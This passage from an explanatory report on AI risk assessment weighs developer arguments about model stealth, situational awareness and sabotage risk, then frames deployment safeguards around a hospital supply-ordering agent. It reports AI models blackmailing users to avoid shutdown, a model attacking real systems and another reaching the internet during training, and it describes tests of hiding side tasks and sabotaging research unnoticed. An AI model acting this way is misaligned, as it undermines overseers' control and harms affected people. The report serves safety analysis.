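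The reviewers also looked for severe harm that people had caused under ordinary oversight without exceptional stealth. They chose two faulty software releases, at Knight Capital in 2012 and at CrowdStrike in 2024.

Knight Capital lost about $460 million, which is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage meets the threshold, since the reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone.

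Both were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument is mainly about scheming. But DeepMind supports its premise about stealth with the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". That claim makes no exception for accidents, so the CrowdStrike outage alone refutes it as worded.

Deliberate harm may not be as easy. CrowdStrike's controls missed a faulty update that nobody was trying to hide, so they would presumably have missed the same update from a saboteur. But companies release enormous numbers of updates, and the reviewers picked two of the most damaging. A saboteur would have to know in advance which change would get past testing and cause a disaster. The two accidents show that severe harm is possible without stealth, but they provide little evidence about how often a misaligned model could cause it deliberately.

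A third case, which the reviewers mention only briefly, fits DeepMind's argument better. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after one of its traders made unauthorised bets and deliberately hid them from the bank's controls. He was trying to make money rather than harm the bank. His level of skill is debatable, but the reviewers attribute the loss to failed oversight and not to top human-level stealth.

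DeepMind could reply that its oversight is better than that of these three companies, but it would have to describe that oversight and show that it works. The argument would also then depend partly on people's ability to control the model, not only on what the model is unable to do.

The reviewers' stronger objection is that some pathways need neither capability. In one of their scenarios, a coding agent changes the settings of an online service. The change passes automated checks and an engineer approves it. When traffic increases, the service fails and takes down systems at airlines and hospitals. The agent only needs to be able to write and modify code. The scenario is imagined but resembles the CrowdStrike outage closely enough to be plausible.

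A lack of situational awareness can contribute to harm. Claude Mythos 5, for example, attacked real systems after reasoning incorrectly that they were simulated. The damage was far below the reviewers' threshold, but a developer can't assume that a less aware model is always safer.

These objections do not apply to a narrower version of DeepMind's first premise. A model that had to tamper with many pieces of work over several months without anyone noticing would probably need considerable stealth and some understanding of its situation. The lack of either is good evidence against every pathway of this kind, including unlisted ones. But such a model could still cause harm through a single harmful change that someone approves, an honest mistake, or staff who trust it too much.

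### Anthropic's three claims about Opus 4

Anthropic reasoned more cautiously in its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk. It made three general claims about Claude Opus 4:

- **Reliability.** The model is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- **Concealment.** On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
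- **Goals.** It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next, although it may misbehave in rare, isolated cases.

The claim about goals concerns the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. Anthropic also never claims that every pathway requires the same capability. It considers the three claims insufficient on their own, so it also assessed nine pathways individually. Its argument therefore doesn't need DeepMind's first premise, but its list of pathways could still be incomplete.

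In tests and everyday use, Opus 4 often made clear errors on long tasks, even in small software projects, where Anthropic had tried hardest to get good results. Such errors hinder long plans more than short ones. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes a 20-step plan only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). This helps explain why Anthropic says its evidence gives less reassurance about one-off actions.

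Anthropic tested concealment in three ways. One test gave Opus 4 a harmless main task and a harmful side task to complete unnoticed. When the model reasoned in writing, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. In another test, it had to do research badly without a weaker model noticing. It generally either sabotaged the work obviously enough to get caught or did it adequately. The last test involved irregular checks, and Opus 4 did extremely poorly in the conditions most like real use. Anthropic was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability in any of these tests.

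Anthropic studied the model's goals using well over a dozen tests and other techniques, along with hundreds of hours of human interaction. It had also tried its methods in two exercises on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave in subtle ways, and the methods caught the problem both times. These results give some idea of how good the search was, but Anthropic accepts that such models are hard to make realistic and that it probably hasn't found every concerning behaviour.

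The claims also depend on one another. Anthropic trusts its tests of the model's goals partly because Opus 4 seemed unable to recognise the tests and hide bad behaviour in all of them. If a later model could do this, Anthropic would lose both the claim about concealment and much of its evidence about goals. It expected that relatively near-future models might be able to subvert many of its tests, and it did not extend the report's conclusions to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

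### The argument in 2026

Google DeepMind still uses the shared-capability argument. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests (the report elsewhere mentions five). Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind replied that this tendency was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model lacked sufficient stealth and situational awareness. The reply is reasonable for a long campaign of deception but less convincing for a single lie that someone acts on.

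The evidence for the second premise has since weakened. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), published in February, reports a success rate of almost 100% on three awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently, including the one in which the model has to change its own writing limit. The model's results on the other awareness tests were inconsistent and its stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's, so it remained below the company's alert threshold. The improvement may come partly from testing the model in "Deep Think" mode. Even so, a gain of this size within three months makes it risky to rely on a capability staying absent until the next round of tests.

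The company has also given the two capabilities a more formal role. In September 2025, the misalignment thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* were only illustrative, with no explicit criteria for accepting risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, introduces a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when the company can no longer rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control. The model only has to be able to get round "basic oversight mechanisms", so the threshold is more cautious than one requiring top human-level stealth.

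Google DeepMind considers a model's risk acceptable if it reaches none of the critical levels in the company's framework, because it should then lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This extends the shared-capability argument to misuse as well as misalignment. The company sets the levels by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and finding the minimum capabilities they require. The method is sensible, but it can't establish what an unforeseen path would require.

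Once a model reaches the tracked level, the company can no longer argue that the model is unable to cause the harm. It may instead accept the risk because its safeguards are good enough, or because the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

Tendencies are also hard to measure. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated auditor was set up for red teaming. Gemini 3 models also showed notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models. Some models recognised that they were being tested, which usually made them behave more safely but sometimes less safely. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* concludes that such tests often can't provide an upper or lower limit on how often a model will misbehave in real use.

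Anthropic's general claims have also weakened somewhat. By its April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview, it no longer graded any factor as strong, so the model's limitations gave moderate reassurance at best. The caveat about isolated misbehaviour remains relevant. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in AI agents from the most capable models, a year after similar experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. A model doesn't need a persistent goal to do something like this once, and some pathways require only one such act.

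## Deciding whether to deploy with a map that may be incomplete

The hospitals have to decide whether to let the agent place orders, even though they can't prove that their list of pathways is complete or that every pathway needs an ability the agent lacks. Waiting is risky too, because the buyers who do the job now also misread emails and let stock run out.

One policy is to cover every pathway before deploying. Another is to concentrate on the few with the worst outcomes, which is roughly what AI developers do when they set capability thresholds.

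### Covering everything or starting with the worst

The main reason to cover every pathway is that nobody can rank one without following it to its end. An agent that misreads an email about a delay could leave patients without drugs, even though the error itself sounds trivial. Minor harms can also add up.

However, analysts can't know when they have covered everything, so in practice "every pathway" means "every pathway on the list". The policy can then discourage people from searching. If the hospitals won't launch until every listed pathway has a safeguard, and each safeguard takes two weeks to build, then finding a 33rd pathway delays the launch by two weeks, and analysts can avoid that delay by not looking for more.

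Two reasons to start with the worst outcomes are that staff have limited time and some harms can't be undone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) takes this approach. Its four thresholds match the threats in the company's February 2026 risk report: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model, and automated research.

This policy fails in a different way if the map has gaps. Analysts can rank only the pathways they have listed, so a severe one that nobody has thought of gets no attention. The safeguards also tend to suit particular pathways; for example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons doesn't prevent harms involving infusion sets.

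A threshold can be based on a model's general capability instead of a particular pathway to harm. In late 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. They favour measuring capability with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Such a measure could help analysts decide when to search for pathways again, but it wouldn't help them decide where to search. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning.

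Which policy works better depends partly on how much risk the map leaves out. As before, the listed pathways have a 4 in 10,000 chance per year of injuring a patient. Suppose the worst three account for 3 of the 4. With the same amount of work, the analysts could cut the risk from those three by 90%, cut the unlisted risk by a quarter by searching for more pathways, or cut every risk by 40% by building general safeguards. The table shows the total expected number of injuries per 10,000 years of operation.

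| How the analysts spend their time | If the unlisted risk is 1 | If the unlisted risk is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| No further work | 5 | 13 |
| The worst three pathways | 2.3 | 10.3 |
| A search for more pathways | 4.75 | 10.75 |
| General safeguards | 3 | 7.8 |

If the gaps in the map are small, working on the worst three pathways is the better choice. If they are large, only the general safeguards bring the total risk below the hospitals' limit of 10. With these invented percentages, general safeguards become the better choice once the unlisted risk passes 2.75. The hospitals don't know the unlisted risk, so they have good reason to divide their time. They should spend some of it searching for missing pathways, which also improves their estimate of what they have missed.

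### Safeguards that don't depend on the pathway

A general safeguard limits the damage even if nobody foresaw the cause. The simplest is to give the agent fewer permissions. The hospitals could let it reorder only items that each hospital already uses, from suppliers already on file, and pass everything else to a person. That would stop the order for ill-fitting infusion sets whether the agent had misread an email, obeyed a forged one or learned a bad habit in training.

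Spending limits can also work whatever the cause. A limit on total spending closes the gap left by the £20,000 limit on single orders. If the agent can spend at most c pounds a day, and someone would stop it within t days, then:

loss ≤ c × t

Suppose the agent normally spends £50,000 a day and the hospitals set a daily limit of £80,000. If someone checks the orders every day, the hospitals can lose at most £80,000 before that person steps in, which is less than the £100,000 they classed as a serious loss in their map. If nobody checks for three days over a weekend, they could lose £240,000. The formula is also valid only if the person recognises the problem, which is unlikely if the orders look ordinary.

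The hospitals can make some mistakes easier to undo. They could negotiate the right to cancel any order within 24 hours, and keep the old infusion sets in use until a nurse has tried a new one. Other mistakes can't be undone, such as the agent sending a confidential price to a competitor.

A staged release limits how many people an unforeseen problem can affect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. Models work first in isolated research environments, then for employees and finally for customers, and the company requires a safety review before each new stage. The hospitals could similarly run the agent at one hospital first, then at three, then at all twelve.

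A trial is less reliable for discovering rare problems. If a pathway causes harm about once every two years at any one hospital, a three-month trial at one hospital has about a 12% chance of revealing it. The same trial at three hospitals has about a 31% chance. Neither trial would show what happens when the agent orders for all twelve hospitals at once.

When prevention fails, someone has to notice and stop the agent. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet. The company's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also has a control that can stop its research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order. It is built into the system that runs the models,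 so it doesn't rely on each research project to build its own.

The hospitals should likewise be able to cut off the agent's access to the ordering tool without waiting for the vendor. They also need to practise ordering supplies by hand, because the wards will still need saline after someone stops the agent.

The next table supposes that the map omitted seven pathways and that the hospitals had adopted the measures above.

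| Unlisted pathway | What would limit it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders infusion sets that don't fit | The rule against new items | It orders the wrong one of two sets that the hospital already uses |
| It buys the same stock four times, at £15,000 each | The daily limit and the right to cancel | Nobody notices within 24 hours |
| A forged email diverts glove orders to an unknown company | The list of known suppliers | The email favours a supplier on the list |
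| An employee makes the agent buy overpriced gloves | Very little | The fraud continues, because the item, supplier and quantities all look normal |
| The agent thinks the shelves are full and orders nothing | Very little | The ward runs out |
| It types a confidential price into a search engine | Removing its web search | Nobody can undo the leak |
| Five hospital groups' agents compete for saline | The daily limit, slightly | The last group to order gets none |

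Most of these measures restrict what the agent does, and they work best when a harmful action is large, sudden or unusual. They do little about an order that the agent fails to place, or about the glove fraud, which costs the whole group £27,000 a month in small, regular amounts. A general safeguard therefore depends on an assumption about what harm will look like, although the assumption is much less specific than a list of pathways. To cover missing orders, the hospitals need a safeguard against the shortage itself, such as the separate three-day reserve.

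Safeguards can also create pathways to harm. The daily limit could stop the agent from ordering enough oxygen in an epidemic, and the rule against new items could leave a ward with nothing when a supplier closes. Someone must be available to make exceptions quickly, including at weekends. The analysts should add those exceptions to the map, since a fraudster might try to obtain one.

OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can still help. It says the Hugging Face attack showed why it shouldn't rely on isolation alone. But layers add less protection if one fault can disable several of them. Suppose the hospitals have three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, independently. All three would fail together 0.1% of the time. If all three also run in the same ordering software, and there is a 2% chance of a fault that disables them all, the chance of losing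 all three rises to about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high.

### Keeping the map current

A named person needs the authority to change the map and suspend the agent. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models, proposes changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy and receives reports that staff have broken it. Such a role is unusual among AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Anthropic 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, while the median for twelve companies is 0%.

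The purchasing manager would be a poor choice as the hospitals' owner, because suspending the agent would worsen that manager's own figures. The chief pharmacist might be better, with help from someone who understands the software.

The owner also needs to know which changes require a review and what to do until it is finished:

| Change | What to review | Until the review is finished |
|---|---|---|
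| The agent gets a new tool, such as one for paying invoices | Every pathway that the lack of this tool had closed | Keep the tool switched off |
| Ward staff can now instruct the agent | Who could misuse it, and which requests it might misunderstand | Accept instructions only from the purchasing office |
| The vendor supplies a more capable model | Pathways that the analysts dismissed because the agent couldn't manage a step | Keep the old model, or try the new one at one hospital |
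| Someone reports an incident or a near miss | Every pathway that shares a step or safeguard with it | Have a person approve orders of that kind |

AI developers have similar triggers. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed. If Anthropic concludes that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish its analysis. Staff could therefore be using the model for weeks before outsiders learn about the greater risks.

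OpenAI promises to revise its reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. For its most capable models, it also checks at least every six months whether the reports need updating. A hospital can't rely on this schedule for its own reviews, because OpenAI won't know when a ward changes its pumps.

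Incidents can force a broader revision. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework and tightening permissions across its research systems (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

The thresholds also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic (2026) says it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May to better match the threat it had in mind. If the hospitals rely on a promise in a vendor's policy, they should record in their map which version contains it.

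An expiry date is useful only if something happens when it passes. Anthropic reports that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and then lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work. This was a reasonable response to a short delay, but a busy hospital could use the same argument to put off every review. To prevent this, the hospitals could set the ordering tool to lower the limit for orders without approval automatically from £20,000 to £1,000 when the map expires, until the owner signs a new map. The overseers would then have so many orders to approve that managers would want the review finished.

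### What laws and company promises require

A law or policy might require a list of risks, a method for finding them, or a justification that the list leaves out nothing important.

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing the 2025 Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria. The Code requires "a structured process" for identifying risks. Signatories list the risks their model might pose to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, taking account of incidents and near misses, and then decide which are systemic. They must also include four named risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They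 then develop scenarios for each systemic risk.

The Code therefore requires both a list and a method. Companies must also justify accepting the risks that remain, but they don't have to argue separately that their list is complete. A conscientious company would discuss possible gaps anyway, because it can't show that the total risk is acceptable without considering what it might have missed.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally. In effect, each company describes its own method. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The glove fraud and the infusion-set failure both fall far below these thresholds.

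The California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though it is still unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies some reason to promise less, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a promise to search for new risks every three months than a promise to "consider emerging risks".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both the European and the Californian rules. It covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internally used models only in some cases, and only for risks from circumventing oversight, so it might not cover an employee's open misuse of an internal model.

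Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to give "our criteria for determining which catastrophic risks (i.e., threat models) we assess" and to specify those threat models, including at least the ones behind the four thresholds. Outsiders can use the criteria to question why a risk was left out, but Anthropic doesn't promise to show that it has found every risk that meets them.

The policy asks internal reviewers to look for "analytical gaps". External reviewers assess the quality of the information and reasoning and say where they disagree. They could object that a threat model is missing, but the policy doesn't specifically ask them to check for missing threat models. A full external review is required in only two cases. The first is when a report covers a model that passes the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits important information. The second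 is when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests a review.

Developers also have to decide what to do if the argument for safety isn't good enough. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. In the current version, it recommends that every developer be required to make a strong argument for safety, but says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful companies pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. It does promise to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

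In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI considers it better to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments that a company won't follow. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and it notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing well on tasks. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI describes as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear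 power.

The accompanying guidelines are mostly about safeguards. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that they cover training, isolation and monitoring, with monitors that can catch known kinds of misbehaviour. The closest thing to a test of completeness is a "dissent report", in which someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case and independently assesses the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. OpenAI must also be ready to pause all affected runs if a new problem might invalidate the safety case.

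The dissent report is a good idea because it gives someone the job of finding what the team missed, although a colleague with the same background as the team would add little.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning training, not deployment inside or outside the company (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). Feakins and colleagues, like AISI, take a safety case to be about use in a particular setting. If a vendor tells the hospitals that its model has a safety case, they should ask whether the case covers training the model or using it to buy medical supplies.

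| | A list of risks? | A method for finding them? | A justification that the list is complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with four risks that every signatory must include | Yes, in outline | No, but companies must justify accepting the remaining risk |
| California's SB 53 | Only the kinds of harm in its definition | A description of the company's own | No |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Yes, with at least four threat models | Criteria for selecting risks | No |
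| OpenAI's training guidelines | Not explicitly | A dissent report, but no named method of hazard analysis | Perhaps implied by "comprehensive" |

### How developers' frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, revised March 2026) reports overall scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

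| What the framework should contain | Result |
|---|---|
| Coverage of known risks | The highest scores were 63% for OpenAI and 43% for Google DeepMind |
| Reasons for leaving risks out | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% |
| A process for finding unknown kinds of risk | All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% |
| All criteria for identifying risks | Scores ranged from 7% to 32%, with a median of 16% |

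A score of 10% means a framework barely mentions the subject. OpenAI and Meta, for example, publish criteria for including a risk, such as that it must be plausible, measurable and severe, but they don't explain which criteria the excluded risks fail to meet. Cohere says it excludes nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because research on their likelihood is too immature. Readers can at least dispute this reason, but it is weak, because poor research on a risk doesn't show that the risk is small.

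No company committed to looking for kinds of risk it hadn't already named. Amazon and G42 suggested that red teaming might reveal some, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on each criterion could score 47% on identifying risks, but no more than 10% on searching for unknown risks, because no competitor does better.

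The scores reflect what companies promised in their frameworks, so a company with good private practices could score badly. Stelling and colleagues also checked only whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework.

Anthropic's scores are based on version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. Its score for explaining exclusions might be higher now that its risk reports have to state how it chooses threat models. Its score for finding unknown risks might not change, because those reports don't have to include a search for new kinds of threat.
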